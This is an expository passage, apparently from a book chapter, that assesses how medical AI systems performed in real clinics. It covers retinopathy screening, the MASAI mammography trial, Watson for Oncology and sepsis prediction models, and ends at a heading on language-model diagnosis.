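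These tests used stored photographs, and Google's main results came from photographs clear enough to grade. Google's team later repeated the test with 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, again using only gradable ones. The program did well on patients from a new country, but the test did not measure how often a nurse in a Thai clinic would take a photograph the program could read.

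### Google's system in eleven Thai clinics

According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of patients each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's program could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

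For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), Google researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months to interview nurses and watch them work with the program. The nurses had good reasons to want it. Most were comfortable judging whether an eye was abnormal but did not know how to grade the damage. Some hoped to learn from the program, or to use its results to convince doctors who, as one nurse said, "don't believe us."

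The designers set the program to reject photographs below a certain quality, so that it would not miss disease in a blurred or dark image. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poorly lit rooms, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Under the study's original rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. For some this meant losing a day's work or finding transport. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in rejected pictures, and some spent time retaking or editing these pictures.

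The program also ran on remote servers, so clinics had to upload every photograph, and queues formed where the internet connection was slow. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

A test of accuracy would not have counted any of these problems as errors. Rejecting doubtful images even protects a program's measured accuracy, because the images it does not read are left out of the score, but the patients whose images are rejected then have to travel.

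The researchers fixed part of the problem during the study. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) says they changed the rules so that a specialist first reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records, and patients no longer automatically had to travel. The program was useful when it worked. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with it. Beede also said that patients cared less about whether a person or a computer read their photographs than about how the visit went.

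A larger study ran in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the program was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients. It had therefore kept its accuracy in real clinics, despite the problems that Beede's team had seen. The program was not yet replacing the work of retinal specialists, who checked every image as a precaution.

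Accuracy would still leave Thailand short of specialists. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, either for eye disease or because of an unreadable image or poor vision. If Thailand met its 60% target and referred patients at the same rate, the number of referrals would be

4,500,000 × 0.60 × 0.315 = about 850,000 a year

or roughly 4,250 for each retinal specialist. Other eye doctors could see some of these patients, and a specialist who no longer has to read every photograph has more time for them. Even so, faster screening can simply move the queue from the photographs to the treatment.

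### IDx-DR and diagnosis without a doctor

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is autonomous, meaning staff act on its result without a clinician first reviewing the case. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, they refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise they tell the patient to return for another test in a year. A primary care clinic can therefore complete the test without an eye doctor.

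Abràmoff's team tested IDx-DR in the kind of clinic that would use it, because no doctor would catch its errors. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after a few hours' training. For comparison, a specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, both above the targets set in advance, and the FDA authorised it in 2018.

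These figures are lower than those from the stored photographs of 2016, but they are better evidence about practice. IDx-DR also gave a result for 96% of the patients whose eyes were photographed. Unlike the Thai nurses, the staff could use eye drops to widen a patient's pupils when the first pictures were not good enough, and the system signalled when to try again. But they were working in a trial and may have had more time for each patient than staff in a busy clinic.

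In a randomised trial published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues tested whether autonomous screening reached more people. They studied 164 children and young adults with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated examination at their diabetes appointment had it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an examination within six months. Most of this advantage came from doing the test during the appointment. Taking a photograph then and having a specialist read it later might have worked about as well, although the patient would have left without a result. About a third of the patients whose automated test was abnormal did not go on to see an eye doctor. The trial did not measure whether screening improved anyone's sight.

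### Authorised devices and paid claims

Wu, Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes created specifically for AI, to measure how much doctors were using medical AI devices (*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, 2023). The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, but the researchers found only 16 AI procedures with their own codes, and only four of those appeared in more than 1,000 claims.

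| Procedure | Claims | Code in use since |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan | 67,306 | 2018 |
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy | 15,097 | 2021 |
| Measuring fatty deposits in the heart's arteries | 4,459 | 2021 |
| Assessing liver disease from an MRI scan | 2,428 | 2021 |

These counts understate the use of medical AI. Radiologists usually bill for a scan in the same way whether or not they use AI, so most radiology products don't appear. Half of the procedures had also had a billing code for only about a year or less. The count is more informative for eye screening, because autonomous tests had their own code. Wu and colleagues estimate that their data covered about 40% of American claims, which would put the national total for these tests at around 38,000 in two and a half years. The data mostly left out people over 65, so the true figure may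 well be higher. But about 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, and most of them should have their eyes checked every year or two. Use was very low but growing exponentially.

Payment probably held back the use of autonomous eye tests. In 2021 Medicare paid $45.36 for a test, while private insurers in the sample paid a median of $127.81. Suppose a camera and software cost a clinic $15,000 a year, an invented figure that leaves out staff time. The clinic would need to test 331 Medicare patients a year to cover that cost, or 118 privately insured ones. A small practice might not have that many patients due for a test. Wu and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in richer, metropolitan areas with academic medical centres, as one would expect if only large or well-funded clinics could afford it.

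Doctors used the blood-flow analysis, for which Medicare paid about $930, far more than the eye test. This at most suggests that higher payment increased use, because the analysis got its own billing code three years earlier and serves different patients. Radiologists adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, a product of doubtful value, after Medicare raised its payment. A clinic might also decide against a useful eye test because the test would lose money.

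The number of authorised devices has kept growing, passing 1,200 by July 2025. But authorisation only allows a company to sell a device, and most of these devices have no public record of how often clinicians use them.

### The Swedish trial of sorted mammograms

Radiologists also tried deep learning on mammograms. In Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the software determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, a job CAD had not done. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

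Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% scored 10.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but hid the marks until the radiologist chose to display them at the end of the reading. The program labelled about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

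| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so nearly every additional recall led to an additional diagnosis. The facilities in Fenton's study had recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and found almost no additional cancers. American radiologists already recall far more women than Swedish ones, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

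Finding more cancers helps only if those cancers would have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, as one would hope from earlier detection. Detections of the least aggressive form of carcinoma in situ did not increase. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the slowest-growing grade, from 67 to 100, and some of those might never have harmed the women who had them.

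### What the interval cancers showed

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew afterward. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so fewer of them would be good evidence that the additional detections mattered.

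*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard double reading group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio between the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit was just low enough to do so.

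Gommers and colleagues could not rule out that the true difference was zero. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore claims more than the trial established when it says that the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Large interval cancers fell from 48 to 38 and the more aggressive types from 59 to 43. These numbers are encouraging but small, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptions.

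Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%  
262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

By this formula, sensitivity rises whenever radiologists find more cancers, even if some are harmless. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Perhaps many of the other 65 would have been found at the next screening, in which case AI led to their being found up to two years earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms. Later screening rounds should help show how many there were of each kind. The trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer.

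The trial is strong evidence that the software can safely replace much of the second reading. A screening programme short of radiologists could adopt the software for that reason alone, even if detecting the additional cancers turned out to be less valuable than it appears.

### From extra marks to fewer readings

American radiologists who used CAD still read every mammogram and then had to dismiss several false marks as well. In MASAI, the software cut the reading by almost half. It was calibrated to give about 70% of mammograms a low score, and it put no marks on those. A mark was therefore more informative, because it appeared only when the woman's risk was above average.

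The investigators intended the scores to influence the radiologists. A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should recall fewer healthy women, and should look harder at the highest-scoring ones, where cancer is much more common. This risks automation bias, the tendency to defer to a program even when it is wrong, but the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose mammograms the program had labelled extra-high risk. Hernström and colleagues say this freedom to overrule the program helped keep false alarms low.

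The software had improved greatly since 1998, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from giving it a new role. Hernström and colleagues compare their results with two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. They suggest that the larger gain in MASAI may be due to different software, or to radiologists seeing its scores and marks while reading. Separating these explanations would require a trial that compares different roles for the same program.

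The Swedish programme also had a better reason to buy the software than American hospitals had to buy CAD. It paid for two readings of every mammogram, so each reading the software made unnecessary saved time for radiologists, who were scarce. Whether the software also saves money depends on its price, and the trial's economic analysis has not yet settled that question.

### Use outside the trial

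Some screening programmes began using AI before the final results were available. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several in Sweden and Denmark had already introduced it, mainly because they lacked radiologists, and that randomised trials were under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, says that many Swedish regions have started to use AI and that adding the software to existing systems is fairly easy.

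Results elsewhere have been favourable, though the evidence is weaker. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, cites two non-randomised studies in which radiologists using AI found 17% and 18% more cancers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's screening programme, where radiologists chose when to use the software. The researchers adjusted for differences between the women whose mammograms were read with AI and those whose were read without it, but this could not make the comparison as fair as a randomised one.

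MASAI's result may not apply everywhere. The trial used one program and one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists recall only about 2% of women. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate.

The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. A screening programme that buys the newer version will probably send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but nobody has tested that version in a trial like MASAI.

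## Watson for Oncology and sepsis alarms, 2011 to 2026

MYCIN did well in a blinded test but was never used on a ward. By contrast, hospitals adopted two of the best-known systems of the 2010s before independent researchers had published a proper test of either. Hospitals on five continents had already signed up for IBM's Watson for Oncology, and hundreds of American hospitals had already switched on the Epic Sepsis Model.

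The computer Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM then looked for medical uses, and by about 2014 it was selling Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients.

### How Watson for Oncology ranked treatments

Staff typed in the patient's details, or the hospital paid to connect Watson to its records. Watson then listed possible treatments, with its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and those not recommended in red. It also displayed supporting journal articles.

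IBM's marketing gave the impression that the rankings came from the medical literature. A 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that they came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. These doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment each kind of patient should get, then reinforced the training with cases from their own hospital. The search for articles only added background reading. Watson for Oncology was therefore close to an expert system in the strict sense, with Sloan Kettering's preferences as its knowledge base.

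STAT's reporters watched three specialists and five IBM engineers train the program on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what to recommend for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation specialist doubted whether any treatment should be labelled green, meaning recommended, without a trial to support it, but they still had to choose the colours. A doctor elsewhere could not tell whether a green label was based on a large trial or on the judgement of the few people who trained the program.

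Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. That is a fair reason to ask Sloan Kettering for advice, but the program learned its trainers' preferences, not which patients lived longer, so there was little reason to expect it to do better than they did.

Watson for Oncology was also slow to build and update. After nearly six years it covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, said that guidelines for advanced lung cancer had changed within a week of one conference presentation, and that Watson could not be updated that quickly.

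Watson's recommendations were less well explained than MYCIN's. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, though he normally used the drug only when it had. The supporting article was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and the program could not show why it had recommended the drug for a patient without that spread.

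### What a concordance study measures

Most early research on Watson for Oncology consisted of concordance studies, in which doctors entered their own patients' cases into the program and counted how often its advice matched the treatment they had chosen. Such a study can reveal gross errors, but it treats the doctors' choice as the right answer, so the program cannot score better than the doctors.

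The program in the earlier invented example was more accurate than the doctor, but its concordance with the doctor would be at most 80%. The two could agree only on the 750 of 1,000 patients that both got right and the 50 that both got wrong. A program that copied all the doctor's decisions, including the 200 mistakes, would have 100% concordance and correct none of them, although it might still save time or reassure someone.

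Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. STAT reported that Watson and doctors at a Danish hospital agreed in only about 33% of cases, and that the hospital decided not to buy it. A senior doctor there said the program relied too heavily on American studies. That may well be right, but the agreement rate alone could not show whose treatments were better.

Watson's agreement with doctors varied widely. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared Watson with a tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together, on 638 patients with breast cancer at Manipal Hospitals in India. Zhou and colleagues (2019) compared it with oncologists on 362 patients in China. Both studies counted it as agreement if Watson had marked the doctors' chosen treatment green or orange.

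| Country | Cancer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| China | Ovary | 96% |
| India | Breast | 93% |
| China | Lung, breast | a little over 80% |
| China | Rectum | 74% |
| China | Colon, cervix | 64% |
| China | Stomach | 12% |

Much of this variation reflects differences in local practice. A hospital in Thailand told STAT that its oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer instead of American ones. In South Korea, national insurance did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. IBM said hospitals could customise the program, but the Thai doctors saw little point in having it repeat their own guidelines back to them.

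The Indian figure is also partly a result of the study's design. Agreement was 73% at first. The board then reconsidered the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing the program's advice, and agreement rose to 93%. The investigators added this second review because new treatments had appeared since some of the original decisions. But the board did not reconsider the cases where it had agreed with Watson, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

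Watson's agreement with specialists matters more in hospitals that lack them. S. P. Somashekhar told STAT that for every case Manipal's board discussed, there were five it had no time for. A hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly every time. If the program could reproduce a good specialist's choices, those patients might have gained a great deal. They would also have been the most exposed to its errors, since nobody there was qualified to notice them. To find out whether Watson helped, researchers would have had to compare the treatment and survival of such patients with and without it, and IBM had completed no such study by 2017.

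### The MD Anderson project

Watson's best-known failure was the Oncology Expert Advisor, a separate product from Watson for Oncology. The University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston built it using IBM's technology. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), it was meant to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia so that doctors could offer advice and match patients to clinical trials. The hospital put the project on hold after more than three years.

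A university audit found that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on the project and had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The audit is evidence that the project was badly managed, but the auditors expressly gave no opinion on whether the system worked.

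Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT that her team spent many hours getting Watson to process the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records, and that the program had too few patients to learn from. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer are not many once divided into groups that respond differently to treatment. The hospital had also changed its records software, and the adviser did not work with the new system. IBM replied that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology.

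### IBM's defence and the sale of the business

IBM said Watson for Oncology was at an early stage, was improving quickly and already saved doctors time. Some customers agreed. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, the head of the Watson program said it helped junior doctors challenge their seniors, because everyone in the room could see the evidence on the screen.

Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson for Oncology, saying that nobody had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because nearly everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, whereas most cancer patients without Watson already had an oncologist. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the program recommended a chemotherapy that doctors had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer, STAT reported. One of the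 doctors found the accompanying articles reassuring but said he had learned nothing new.

In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's advice as "unsafe and incorrect". In one example, Watson recommended that a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely receive a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said this was a test on an invented patient. The same year The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or cut back Watson projects (article reposted by Low, 2018). In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for a little over $1 billion. IBM had paid $2.6 billion for one of the companies that formed part of that business.

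### What the Epic Sepsis Model predicted

Hospitals had to pay for Watson for Oncology for each patient, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model came with software that many hospitals already used. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records covering more than half of American patients, released the model in 2018 to monitor those records for signs of sepsis.

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Up to a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are vague, so an early warning could be very valuable.

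Epic's sepsis model was a regression formula. It gave weights to items in the patient's record, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures, then added up the weights and converted the total into a risk. Epic derived the weights from more than 400,000 hospital visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score ran from 0 to 100 and gave the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours, and hospitals typically set the alarm at 5 or 6. The model recalculated the score every 15 minutes without anyone having to type in data.

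### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

The Michigan team mainly measured discrimination, the share of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by risk, as the SUPPORT study did. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The team found 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

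With the alarm set at 6, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians who responded only to each patient's first alarm would still have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

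Even that figure overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to most of the 843 patients. The alarm could have helped only the 183 who had not received timely treatment, or one patient for every 38 stays flagged. With so many useless alarms, alert fatigue is almost inevitable. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

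### Detecting the doctor's suspicion

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because of how Epic had defined sepsis when it built the model. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in essence trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

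Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this worse. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test that looks for bacteria. Suppose the doctor does so at 10:00, the model's score crosses the threshold at 10:15, and the patient first meets the formal criteria for sepsis at noon. Measured against those criteria, the alarm came nearly two hours early. But it came 15 minutes after the doctor had acted on a suspicion of sepsis, and the antibiotic order helped raise the score.

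In a later Michigan study of about 77,000 patients, researchers measured how much the timing mattered by leaving out more and more of the later scores (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

| Scores included | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

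Before a doctor showed any suspicion, the model was hardly better than guessing. Some of the drop would occur with any model, since patients have fewer signs of illness early on. The researchers only suspect that the model picked up clinicians' behaviour. Whatever the cause, the 87% largely reflects performance at times when the model could no longer help.

This kind of error is easy to overlook because the model is accurate on past records. The Leeds program lost accuracy when it moved to new hospitals, but the Epic model could lose most of its usefulness within the same hospital, even while its score on a conventional test stayed the same.

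### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the 2021 study. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the model was meant to catch patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss, and that it would probably have caught 183 of them. Epic also said that the Michigan team had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients and had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.

The point about the 183 patients is fair, since even a few early treatments might justify some false alarms. The point about the threshold is weaker, because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases than the 67% already missed. The 63% does not depend on the threshold, because it measures only how the model ranks patients.

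Responding to complaints about secrecy, Epic told MedCity News (2021) that its customers could see the full formula. It also cited a Colorado study in which the model was more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites tests of the first version at different hospitals, in which discrimination ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. A hospital therefore had to test the model to know whether it would work there.

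### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital system could train on its own patients. The new version combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. Epic also replaced billing codes with a standard clinical definition of sepsis.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of the model during 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its alarm figures use the thresholds at which each version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

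| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site and depended much less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs that organs are short of oxygen), it still ranked 80% to 90% of pairs correctly. When it was right, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

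Most alarms were still false. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The right alert threshold ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alarms or far too few. The study also counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so it could not show whether the model would have caught the patients who most needed it, those whose sepsis doctors never recognised.

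The high discrimination is also partly due to easy comparisons. A patient with sepsis is much easier to tell from one with a sprained wrist than from another who is ill enough to be admitted. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. About two thirds were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The model ranked 89% of pairs correctly overall, but 75% among patients admitted from the emergency department.

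Dutta and colleagues also found that sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of the same visits, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. The model's discrimination ranged from 85% to 94% across those definitions. A company or hospital that reports a single figure can therefore make the model look better or worse by its choice of definition.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. But more than 100 health care organisations, many of which run several hospitals, were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

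### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University left antibiotics out of the inputs to their sepsis alarm, TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System). Before switching it on at each hospital, they met clinicians to explain it and fit it into the local workflow. At one hospital it replaced an Epic pop-up that, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria for inflammation and organ trouble. TREWS instead prompted the clinician to open the alert, look at the reasons for it and record whether the patient had sepsis.

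Staff at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, over two years. TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and about a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In the Michigan study, the first version of Epic's sepsis model flagged 33% of cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the groups, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than the others, an absolute difference of 3.3 percentage points.

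This compares prompt with slow responses, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Patients who got a prompt response may have had better prospects anyway. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might leave an alert unanswered and also give worse care in other ways.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose TREWS does nothing for patients. Of 2,000 flagged patients, half arrive on quiet shifts, when 14% die, and half on busy shifts, when 20% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones. The death rates would be

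prompt confirmation: (800 × 14% + 400 × 20%) / 1,200 = 16%  
no prompt confirmation: (200 × 14% + 600 × 20%) / 800 = 18.5%

Patients with a prompt response would appear to have a 14% lower risk of death, even though the alert had saved nobody. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many such factors, including how ill the patients were, so their comparison is fairer than this example. But they could adjust only for what the records contained. In the TREWS group's data, clinicians dismissed alerts more often in the evening and at night, and when patients lacked the typical symptoms. Suchi Saria, who led the research, had also founded a company to sell the system.

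The TREWS results are still encouraging, particularly because they show that busy clinicians will respond to a sepsis alert when a reasonable share of the alerts are true. The commentary that contrasts TREWS with Epic's model overstates the evidence by calling the TREWS study a trial that showed reduced mortality.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Few evaluations of sepsis models measure patients' health. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies did. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of simpler and more complex alerts and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but many of these studies were not randomised.

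Two small randomised trials of sepsis alerts found faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For half of them, a warning flag appeared in the record and the emergency pharmacist received a notice. Their typical time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, against 3.0 for the other half, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (24.1 against 22.5). The flag came from the first version of Epic's model, so even a weak model may be useful when someone is responsible for acting on it, although the trial cannot separate the flag's effect from the pharmacist's. In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the typical time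 fell by only four minutes.

A third trial, of an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, found almost no difference in early treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) reports that Scott and colleagues switched on the alert at different sites in random order. The share of patients who received the intended early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other.

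The largest trial, SCREEN (Arabi and colleagues, 2025), used no machine learning. It tested an alert on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia with about 60,000 patients. According to its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert was hidden on all wards at first, and the investigators switched it on in five more wards every two months, in random order. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure, and confusion or drowsiness. The nurse and the doctor both had to acknowledge it.

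After adjustment, patients on wards with the alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The result depends on how well the investigators separated the alert's effect from other changes over time, and the trial ran from 2019 to 2021, when COVID-19 was changing both the patients and their care. The alert may also have caused harm, as more patients on wards with the alert started dialysis and more had *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

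Wong and colleagues report that the second Epic model predicts sepsis better than the three-sign rule used in SCREEN. The SCREEN rule nevertheless has the strongest evidence of saving lives. One possible reason is that a confused patient with low blood pressure needs a doctor whether or not the cause is sepsis, so many alarms that a validation study would count as false may still have been worth answering.

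## Trials of language models as diagnosticians and advisers, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a sepsis alarm, which monitors for one condition, a language model can answer questions in ordinary language about almost any patient. By 2026 such models were outscoring doctors on most written tests of diagnosis. Researchers had begun to test whether doctors make better decisions with a model's help and, in a few studies, whether patients benefit.

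### Which old obstacles language models remove

A language model reads notes as the doctor wrote them, whereas doctors who used QMR had to translate each patient's story into the program's vocabulary. It also covers every specialty, while the Leeds program covered only abdominal pain and MYCIN only two kinds of infection. Nobody has to write its knowledge base by hand, as the INTERNIST-1 team spent years doing. A clinic that wants the model to follow local guidelines can summarise them in the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each case.

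A doctor who uses a language model in a separate chat window still has to realise that they need help and then copy in the facts. The model can't use a sign that nobody looked for or wrote down. MYCIN's developers could find and correct a faulty rule, but nobody can correct a language model so directly, and a clinic that changes the prompt or the model has to test the system again. Doctors may also reject the model's good advice or accept its bad advice.

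### Results on hard published cases

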